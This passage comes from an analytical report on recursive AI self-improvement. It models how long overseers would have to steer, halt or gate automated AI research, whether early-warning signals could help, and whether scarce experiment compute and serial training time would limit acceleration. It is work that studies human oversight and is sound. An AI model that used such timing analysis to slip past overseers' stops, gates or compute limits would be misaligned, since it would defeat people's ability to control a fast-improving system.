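A mistake about the growth rate adds to this. If overseers believe the doubling time is 60 days but it is actually 40, they will expect fourfold growth over a 120-day delay and get eightfold. Hogg and Huberman also warn that extrapolating to the current state can introduce new instabilities. Prediction is therefore most useful where the delay is moderate and the system is well understood. Nobody has measured the reproduction number, *R*, for AI research, or how quickly the research gets harder, so it is hard to see how prediction could safely make up for a delay of several doubling times.

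### How long overseers of AI would have

A small lead over the expected path of AI progress can grow no faster than ln *R* / *T*, as the previous section showed. Putting this rate into the limits above gives the delay that steering could tolerate if the loop ran at its maximum speed. The table uses a research cycle time, *T*, of 120 days.

| *R* | Shortest doubling time | Longest delay with room for error | Delay at which no correction strength works |
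|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 456 days | 103 days | 658 days |
| 2 | 120 days | 27 days | 173 days |
| 4 | 60 days | 13.5 days | 87 days |

With *R* at 2, overseers who wanted to hold progress close to a planned path would have under four weeks for the whole response.

Only the ratio of the two delays matters here. The condition for steering with room for error is

*d* / *T* < 0.156 / ln *R*

For *R* = 2, the response must take less than 22.5% of a research cycle, and for *R* = 4 less than about 11%.

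A real loop may well leave more time than this. In Burtsev's model, with *R* = 2 and *T* = 120 days, a lead takes about 990 days to double if one cycle of progress makes research about 10% harder, and the tolerable delay is then about 223 days. If the pace of research rises tenfold, the tolerable delay falls to 50 days, and another tenfold rise brings it to 30. Burtsev notes that research may hit other limits, such as the difficulty of coordinating so much parallel work, before it nears the ceiling.

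There may also be less time, because some gains feed back into research faster. In the previous section's example, better code and tools alone have an *R* of 1.1. A lead could then double in 29 days, so the tolerable delay would be six and a half days. If *R* were 1.4, the tolerable delay would be just over two days.

All these figures come from modeling a lead as simple exponential growth. A loop with a built-in delay responds to intervention in a more complicated way, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

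### A single stop

Few overseers of AI try to steer in this way. They are more likely to halt a project, withdraw a model or refuse to approve the next one. These tasks are much easier than holding progress near a chosen path, because overseers only need to act before harm occurs.

Suppose some measured quantity doubles at a steady rate and becomes dangerous at a known level. A stop comes in time if

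*d* < (doublings left before the dangerous level) × (doubling time)

If the dangerous level is four times the present one and the doubling time is 120 days, two doublings are left, so a stop can take up to 240 days. Steering at the same growth rate would require a response within 27 days. A stop can take any number of doubling times and still work if it starts early enough.

Starting early enough gets harder as growth speeds up. The table shows when the clock must start for a response that takes 60 days.

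| Doubling time | Growth during the response | Latest starting point, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.4-fold | 71% |
| 60 days | 2-fold | 50% |
| 20 days | 8-fold | 12.5% |
| 10 days | 64-fold | 1.6% |

In the last row, the overseers have to act when the quantity is below 2% of the dangerous level. They would have to halt valuable work over a danger that still looked remote, and many people would reasonably ask them to wait for more evidence.

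Governments faced this difficulty in 2020. Casella contrasts steering with suppression, a policy of doing little until active cases reach a threshold and then locking down hard. Suppression can work despite the delay if the measures are strong enough and come early, but cases keep rising long after the decision. Reported active cases peaked at about 8 times their level at lockdown in Italy and about 10 times in France. The rise was this large because reports lagged behind infections and patients took about a month to recover. A government therefore has to divide its hospital capacity by this factor when it sets the threshold. If a country has 5,000 intensive-care beds and 4% of active cases need one, the beds would be full at 125,000 cases. If cases will grow eightfold after the decision, the government must lock down before they reach about 15,600. Casella expected that politicians without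 mathematical training might not grasp the size of this factor until it was too late.

The easier condition also requires the overseers to know the level at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If their estimate could be too high by a factor of four, they must act two doublings earlier, which uses up 120 days of the time available if the doubling time is 60 days. There is no agreed figure for the dangerous level, and the error could be much larger than fourfold.

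They must also choose the right quantity to measure. The ceiling of ln *R* / *T* applies only to a lead over the expected path, so a slow research cycle can't be used to work out how many days are left before a stop is due. If growth is accelerating, the remaining doublings take less time than past ones. Two doublings at a steady 60 days each take 120 days, but if the second takes only 30, the total is 90.

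The stop also has to be strong enough to end the growth. Casella estimates that the UK lockdown reduced the number of new infections per case to 0.97. Daily cases levelled off instead of falling, and slightly weaker measures would have left them growing. The equivalent of those weaker measures in AI would be a halt to training new models that left agents free to keep improving code and tools, or a halt at one company while its competitors carried on. A partial stop lengthens the doubling time, which may be worthwhile, but the quantity still reaches the dangerous level unless someone uses the extra time to do more.

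Casella's warning about steering applied particularly to reopening after a lockdown, when governments tried to allow as much activity as they safely could. A laboratory that repeatedly pauses and restarts can tolerate long delays if it begins each pause well below the dangerous level. If it tries to run close to that level to keep up with competitors, it is steering again and needs to respond much faster.

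A gate stops staff from using a new model for research until someone approves it. A slow decision then lengthens *T*, but the new model does no research in the meantime, so overseers can take months to decide without the danger growing through that route. But if the existing model keeps improving the laboratory's tools while the new one waits for approval, that part of the loop continues to grow. The reviewers must also be able to recognise a problem before they approve the model, because any later response is subject to the same delays as before.

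### Early warning signals

Overseers would have more time if they could tell that a system was becoming unstable before anything went wrong. Van Beers and colleagues propose a method that needs no model of the system and relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a point of instability. When recovery is slow, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. The lag-1 autocorrelation measures this resemblance, and it moves towards 1 as a system nears the point of instability.

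The evidence comes from drones with four propellers. The team cut away part of one propeller and had the drone hover, circle or fly between the corners of a box, sometimes in wind from a large fan. The drone's automatic controller compensated for the damage so well that a flight with 10% of a blade missing looked almost the same as one with no damage. At 15% the drone occasionally lost control on demanding flights, and at about 30% it did so consistently. The team calculated the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds in moving windows of 300 readings, or 0.6 seconds, over 247 flights of about a minute each.

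The signal rose with the damage. A typical value from a flight with 10% damage is higher than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 15% damage, it is higher 76% of the time. The signal also rose with damage in a second drone, which had a human pilot and different control software and could still hover with 55% of a blade missing. The differences are clear across many flights, but at 10% damage the signal would be a poor alarm for any single flight.

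The team acknowledges that the method has limits. It needs readings from a healthy system for comparison, and the warning may come too late if the system starts out close to instability. A rise in the signal doesn't show how far away the threshold is or what is causing the trouble. The team suggests that the method could also work for reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars, but tested it only on drones.

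In principle it could also work for AI research. In Burtsev's model, a small lead fades when *R* is below 1, and it fades more slowly as *R* approaches 1 (critical slowing down). But overseers would need years of data to see the change. With *T* at 120 days and research running at ten times the slower pace used above, a lead takes about 264 days to halve when *R* is 0.5 and about 4.4 years when *R* is 0.9.

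The drones produced 300 readings in 0.6 seconds. A laboratory that took one reading a day would need ten months to collect as many, far longer than the 27 days that steering could tolerate at *R* = 2. A measure with many readings an hour, such as the error rate of research agents, would reach 300 quickly, but it would also have to reflect the stability of the whole loop. Van Beers and colleagues describe finding informative variables as an open challenge for many real systems. AI research also changes so much from one model to the next that it may never have the steady, healthy baseline the method needs.

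## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute

The time overseers have depends partly on how much research a laboratory completes in each cycle. Automation can increase research labour much faster than the supply of chips for testing ideas can grow. A chip shortage will hardly matter if the extra AI researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. Otherwise, most of them will be waiting to run experiments, and the supply of chips will limit how fast research proceeds.

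### What laboratories use their chips for

Researchers can rarely work out from theory whether a change to how a model learns will help. They have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two, which takes as much compute for a bad idea as for a good one.

This exploration costs far more than the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that final training runs took 9.6% of it. It puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. The rest paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models the companies never released. Final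 runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Epoch AI notes that companies that copy their rivals' ideas still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Copying might let a company skip much of the testing and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's isn't.

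AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The company split it roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for users in 2025. Anthropic's computing costs have since risen sharply. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that they reached $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than any other operating expense, and that the company's share prospectus lists a shortage of computing power as a significant risk.

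Agents also use research chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, then quadrupling by late August.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

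*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the research effort they produce together, each scaled to equal 1 at today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a laboratory minimising its costs would raise its compute per researcher if researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute.

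When ρ is between 0 and 1, the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and labour and chips are substitutes. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, and effort eventually grows almost in proportion to labour.

At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1, and the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights and *K* fixed, four times the labour gives twice the effort. Each further gain takes more labour than the last, but adding labour can raise effort without limit.

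When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements. As *L* grows, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and drops out of the formula. What remains is

*Y* = α^(1/ρ) × *K*

and no amount of labour can push effort above it.

Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, applies this to software progress in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software progress means better algorithms, data and tools rather than more chips, and *Y* is its speed. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. A laboratory with unlimited superintelligent researchers and today's chips would therefore make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as now. Doubling the chips would double the ceiling.

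The table gives the speed of software progress for equal weights and a fixed supply of chips.

| Research labour | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 3.0× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | 7.7× | 6.0× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 266× | 32× | 18× | 10× | 4.9× |
| 1,000,000× | 250,000× | 1,000× | 109× | 24× | 5.6× |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 1,024× | 32× | 5.7× |

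The three right-hand columns are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but they differ almost 20-fold with a million times. A laboratory could therefore get a lot of help from AI and still not know which column applies to it.

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit software progress to somewhere between 2 and 100 times its current speed. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. If AI research had the same elasticity, the limit would be about six times the current speed.

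### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They begin by showing how much depends on it. In their model, algorithms of quality *A* improve each day by

θ × *A*^φ × *Y*^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how far past progress helps or hinders further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. AI researchers do the work, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. With the number of chips fixed, growth runs away under these conditions:

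| Labour and compute are | Growth runs away if |
|---|---|
| Substitutes | φ + λ > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Complements | φ > 1 |

If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and the weights are equal, the sum is 1.3 for substitutes, which is enough for runaway growth, and 0.9 for Cobb-Douglas, which is just below the required 1. For complements, only φ counts, because research effort stops rising once it reaches the ceiling. Runaway growth would then require a φ above 1, which would mean that a fixed team of human researchers was already enough to set it off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

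One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of computing power. This version assumes that researchers need tests close in size to the largest current models, so it uses research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. Chips got cheaper, but frontier runs grew so quickly that the price of such a test rose faster than pay. The laboratories kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable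 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same purchases support opposite conclusions about whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute, depending on whether a laboratory needs computing power in general or experiments that keep up with frontier models.

The data are too thin to decide between them. The 27 observations each cover one laboratory in one year. Some of the pay figures come from job advertisements, and the headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied it to every laboratory in every year.

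That shortcut weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run never changes, so once the calculation allows for the size of training runs, only headcount varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed, though a wrong but constant ratio would not affect the estimate. The later finding that final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research spending shows how uncertain even the level of the ratio is.

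The contrast between the two versions holds in most of their checks, such as dropping 2024 or using only DeepMind. But calculating the price of computing differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range for complements. With equal weights in the formula above, that would mean a ceiling of about 325-fold. Both researchers later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive.

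### Getting more out of each chip

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which is closer to zero than most estimates for other parts of the economy. Much of its argument is about ways to learn more from the same chips.

One way more AI researchers could make up for scarce compute is by developing more efficient algorithms. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, even if its supply of chips is fixed.

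In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms also raise the frontier, so a laboratory that always wants to test near the frontier gains no extra tests. Forethought objects that, by this reasoning, progress should have slowed over the past decade. Frontier training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so tests close to the frontier became rarer, yet progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against treating researchers and compute as near-perfect complements, because progress would then have fallen along with the number of such tests. It is weaker against a moderately negative ρ, because headcounts at leading laboratories were doubling or tripling each year towards the end of that period, and the added people could have made up for part of the loss.

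Another way is to test on smaller models. If a run one-thousandth the size of a frontier run predicted the result at full scale, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. Training runs that were once frontier-sized are now small enough to use as experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million of these chips at the end of 2025.

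Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews for the AI 2027 forecast in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would get six times as much done, twice the gain in the Cobb-Douglas column. But full automation as Forethought defines it would multiply labour 900-fold. On the same chips, that would cut each researcher's computing power tenfold nearly three times over, and the third cut may slow researchers far more than the first.

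### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The evidence on this is less encouraging. The method Anthropic's agents found, described earlier, worked very well on small models but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale ones. That is only one case, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses 2025 work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress in general depends on scale. In pretraining, algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier ones. Over five years, that is a gain of about 8-fold at small scale and nearly 100-fold at the frontier.

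Many of the best ideas of recent years would have looked modest in a small test, so a laboratory that judged ideas only by such tests would have rejected some of them.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be of any use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 50, capability is 5,000, and doubling algorithm quality raises it to 10,000. Doubling algorithm quality again adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips. If real progress worked like this, a huge supply of AI researchers would produce better algorithms that the laboratory didn't have enough chips to benefit from.

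The same paper also suggests that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. They expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that suit small runs, and no good way to test methods for machines they did not yet have. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to search for methods that suit small runs. Past data can't show whether the pattern is inherent to algorithms or a result of what people chose to look for, since laboratories have never had to work for long without growing computing power.

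### Better judgement, and its limits

More AI researchers can also save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early, but the saving is limited. If one idea in twenty works, perfect judgement about what to test would let the same chips find at most twenty times as many working ideas.

Current agents don't have that judgement. METR measured how much spending more on agents speeds up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but almost stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of experiments. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed, but their returns held up much better. Experiments on a model this small are cheap, so the agents appear to have plateaued because they ran out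 of good ideas rather than because they lacked chips.

Forethought would say that this is a fact about today's agents. Economists' estimates of ρ describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory became as good as the best one there. That is a large effect for an improvement within the ordinary human range. But the sample is small, and the guess doesn't separate the benefit of needing fewer tests from the benefit of having better ideas to put through the same tests.

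Forethought also expects laboratories to reorganise around abundant labour. Estimates of ρ taken over longer periods tend to be nearer zero, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms invent new methods once one input becomes plentiful. Factories take years or decades to do this, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because finding out which new research methods work is itself research, and some of it will need compute.

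In principle, enough AI researchers could replace experiment compute entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which would simulate an experiment without running it. Forethought uses this toy example to show that, with compute fixed, a hard ceiling on progress from adding researchers can't be exactly right in the limit. It wouldn't get around a real shortage, because the AI researchers would themselves run on chips.

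A more practical argument is that laboratories have several routes to better AI and need only one that isn't limited by computing power. They might improve the data or the tools around a model, without running experiments that need a lot of it. But the gains from each route can run out. If the low-level code that drives the chips already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, research can at most double that speed. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that many kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even with AI at the centre of the work.

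Forethought bases its range for ρ mostly on the last argument. It considers it implausible that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below thirtyfold. This is an intuition informed by conversations with people in the field, and Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

### How much the disagreement matters

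Forethought concludes that a shortage of compute probably won't stop a software-driven acceleration in its early stages but could well stop it later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

It also says that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference at first. That is true up to about a hundredfold increase in labour, but at a thousandfold increase the table above shows 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0.

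The later Forethought paper assumes ρ = 0 throughout, so it has no hard ceiling on research effort. Even so, its guess is that a 900-fold increase in research labour would at first speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The formula with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights gives a similar figure, 10. People who disagree about the ceiling can therefore agree about the first jump while disagreeing about whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards. Under its assumptions, the paper gives a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten will.

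In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks this sort of acceleration is a long way off. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that AI's output, however impressive the figures, brings sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

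His figure draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which itself gives a much smaller gap. Growth would sustain itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. The paper roughly estimates 9%, so the loop is a little over 1.6 times too weak. But the 9% is based on Anthropic staff's reports that they work four times as fast with AI, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate. If the true multiple were between 1.4 and 2, the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, the same arithmetic would give 2–4% and a gap of 3 to 7 times. Scarce chips would widen the gap further, as Amdahl's law implies.

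However, the paper also finds that the feedback has been getting stronger. Two of its authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Laboratories could gather better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure how much each team achieves. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

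The survey would help estimate the weights but would provide little information about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 40% if ρ is −0.2, and no manager can judge a difference of one percentage point. An experiment would have to vary labour a hundredfold or more to distinguish the two cases clearly. A hundredfold increase would multiply output by 10 if ρ is 0 and by 6 if ρ is −0.2. Only a laboratory with many chips could run such an experiment, and it would have to divert some of them from the research it was trying to speed up.

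### What a ceiling would mean for overseers

As a rate limit, a shortage of experiment compute never requires anyone to stop and wait for approval.

Even with a low ceiling, research running at that ceiling would be fast by the standards of human institutions. Forethought assumes that software progress has recently doubled AI efficiency about every three months. At that pace, overseers with two doublings left in which to act would have about six months. The table shows how long they would have if research ran at the ceiling.

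| Speed of software progress | One year's progress takes | Two doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 365 days | 182 days |
| 5.7× (ceiling at ρ = −0.4) | 64 days | 32 days |
| 10× (900-fold labour at ρ = −0.2) | 36 days | 18 days |
| 32× (ceiling at ρ = −0.2) | 11 days | 6 days |

These figures don't account for research getting harder over time. At the ceiling, research effort no longer increases to offset the growing difficulty, so progress would gradually slow unless the laboratory added chips. But the slowdown would come at the end of a burst of progress, and overseers would need the extra time at the beginning.

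The ceiling also rises with the number of chips. New data centres raise it only as fast as companies can build them, but a laboratory can raise it much sooner by reassigning its existing chips. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025. A company in that position could roughly double its research compute, and with it the ceiling, by turning customers away. The lost revenue would be a strong deterrent in normal times, but managers who had a self-improving system and were in a close race might accept the loss. An overseer relying on scarce experiment compute would need to know how the laboratory divided its chips from week to week and have a way to enforce that division.

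## Experiments and training runs that take calendar time

A laboratory with plenty of chips still has to wait for some results, because some steps must happen one after another. The length of the longest chain of such steps in a job is called its serial depth. More chips allow more chains to run at once, but they shorten each chain only up to a point.

### Training as a chain of steps

A model learns in steps. At each one, the chips run the model on a batch of text, work out how to adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and make the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so it has to wait. The length of a run is therefore

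run length = (amount of text / batch size) × time per step

More chips can process a bigger batch of text in the same time, so the run needs fewer steps. This works up to the critical batch size, beyond which the model learns less from the same amount of text. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by continuing to train saved copies of two partly trained models with different batch sizes. The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, the team trained a model to slightly better quality with 43% fewer steps.

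The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of how short a training run could be. Its open model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main run. With 17 million tokens per batch, that is about 328,000 steps. At the speed the team reports, its 1,024 chips would take 8.4 seconds for each step and 32 days for the run. Ten times as many chips, with no loss of efficiency, would take 3.2 days. Shortening the run much further is hard because the chips must exchange results within every step.

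The number of steps isn't fixed either. Earlier studies cited by Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of text, so ten times the text would need only about three times as many steps. Better training methods can also raise the limit on batch size. Lockwood, who writes about large-scale computing, notes that a newer method called Muon allows larger batches than the usual method. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory behind the critical batch size no longer fits current practice, and derives a new batch-size schedule that produces better models.

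A shortage of text could make training runs take longer. Laboratories that run out of good new text have to train repeatedly on what they have, and Min (2026) finds in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that smaller batches then work better. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch was a third to a fifth of the size recommended for single-pass training, so each pass took three to five times as many steps. Extrapolating to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, Min estimates that a run could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. No company would wait that long, and larger batches do better under short deadlines, but a company short of text would lose more quality by hurrying than one with plenty.

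Reinforcement learning also proceeds in sequential rounds. In each round, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program updates the model. Because the model writes its attempts one token at a time, long tasks make the rounds longer. If each attempt takes two hours and the model needs 200 rounds, the run takes about 17 days, no matter how many attempts run in parallel. Laboratories can partly overlap the rounds by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version of it.

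### How long runs take

Small experiments are quick. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mix of training text, gives the computing time for tests at several sizes. Figures for complete models come from *Olmo 3*, *EngGPT2* (2026), and the company Arcee AI, which trained Trinity Large.

| Work | Calendar time | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a 30-million-parameter model | 12 minutes | 1 |
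| Test on a 1-billion-parameter model | 15 hours | 16 |
| Test on a 4-billion-parameter model | 53 hours | 32 |
| EngGPT2, pretraining | 23 days | up to 512 |
| Trinity Large, pretraining | about 33 days | 2,048 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 47 days | 512, then 1,024 |
| Olmo 3, post-training | 9 days | varied |
| Olmo 3.1, extra reinforcement learning | 21 days | 224 |

The *LinMix* team trained about 3,000 of the smallest models. With 3,000 chips, it could have trained them all in the same 12 minutes. But a researcher who needs the result of one 53-hour test to design the next can run only about three tests a week on that hardware.

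Fewer figures are available for the leading companies' own runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a training run for a leading model took about three months. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

New models have nevertheless been appearing more often. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, gaps of about six and five months. Its researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March. Willison guesses from a jump in spending on AI that OpenAI staff got access in late July 2026 to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company can produce a new model by giving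 an old one more post-training, so these gaps don't show how often companies train a model from scratch.

### An estimate of the cycle time

The time between new models can differ a lot from the research cycle time, *T*. If a company starts a new model every three months and each takes six months to build, it finishes one every three months, but an improvement still takes at least six months to speed up research. A better estimate of *T* adds up the time for each step that one improvement has to go through.

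| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the idea on small, then larger models | 5 days | 30 days |
| Waiting for the next training run to start | 0 days | 45 days |
| Pretraining | 30 days | 90 days |
| Post-training | 10 days | 30 days |
| Checks before staff can use the model | 5 days | 15 days |
| Total (*T*) | 50 days | 210 days |

The training times come from the figures above, while the times for testing, waiting and checks are assumptions. The 45-day wait is the average if a new run starts every 90 days. A reasonable central guess for the total is about four months, which most of the earlier examples use. An improvement that needs only new post-training skips the wait and the pretraining, so it takes 20 to 75 days. Better code and tools can feed back into the research within days.

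These steps are hard to reorder. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers experiments essential before a lab commits to a long pretraining run. Post-training requires a pretrained model, and labs can run the checks only once they have a model to test.

Much of the time within each step, though, isn't spent on work that has to happen in sequence. Olmo 3's main run took 44.5 days instead of 32, partly because it had only half the chips for the first 9.5 days and partly because of crashes and other engineering problems. Post-training took nine days, with the team trying different settings in parallel. About six of those days went to training, and most of the rest went to evaluation and unstable machines. The same work on the same chips could therefore have taken about 40 days instead of 56. Neither figure includes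 the research behind the model, which the team had done on smaller models.

### How many researchers can work at once

The research between runs is also hard to shorten if extra researchers have nothing separate and useful to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists' models of automated research overlook this limit. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team doing the same research adds no discoveries.

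The usual models allow for diminishing returns but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell imagines a team trying to make a robot factory more efficient. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

He uses the term "parallelisation technology" for anything that lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model, either research inputs or parallelisation technology limits effective research, whichever is scarcer. If a laboratory has 10,000 AI researchers but can keep only 1,000 usefully busy, adding another 10,000 doesn't help,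 but better coordination can help immediately.

What happens after automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves.

| Parallelisation technology improves | Result of automating AI research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | Progress explodes if the usual models predict it |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
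| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

We can't tell from past growth rates which row applies. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers and money, so the other limit rarely mattered. It may start to matter when the number of AI researchers grows much faster than any human workforce could.

He also gives reasons why the limit may be high. Automated researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. They could also become better at research without growing in number. His argument therefore mainly concerns whether acceleration continues after that jump, and it gives overseers little reason to expect a slow start.

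### Repetition among agents

Nathan Lambert expects the losses to appear sooner. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he doubts three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models can keep building their successors, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He argues that adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more "loss and repetition".

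Agents working in parallel can end up testing the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents would try about 63 different ideas, and 200 would try about 87. A coordinator could give each of the first hundred agents a different idea, but the second hundred would still have nothing new to test. Copies of one model also don't pick at random, because their biases, as Trammell notes, are highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, but he expects further training to make teams of AI researchers more varied eventually.

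Lambert also objects that agents do best at improving a single score, while the best human researchers get many ideas to work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at other things. Lambert trains models and his description is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much work the agents repeat or how quickly better coordination reduces that repetition.

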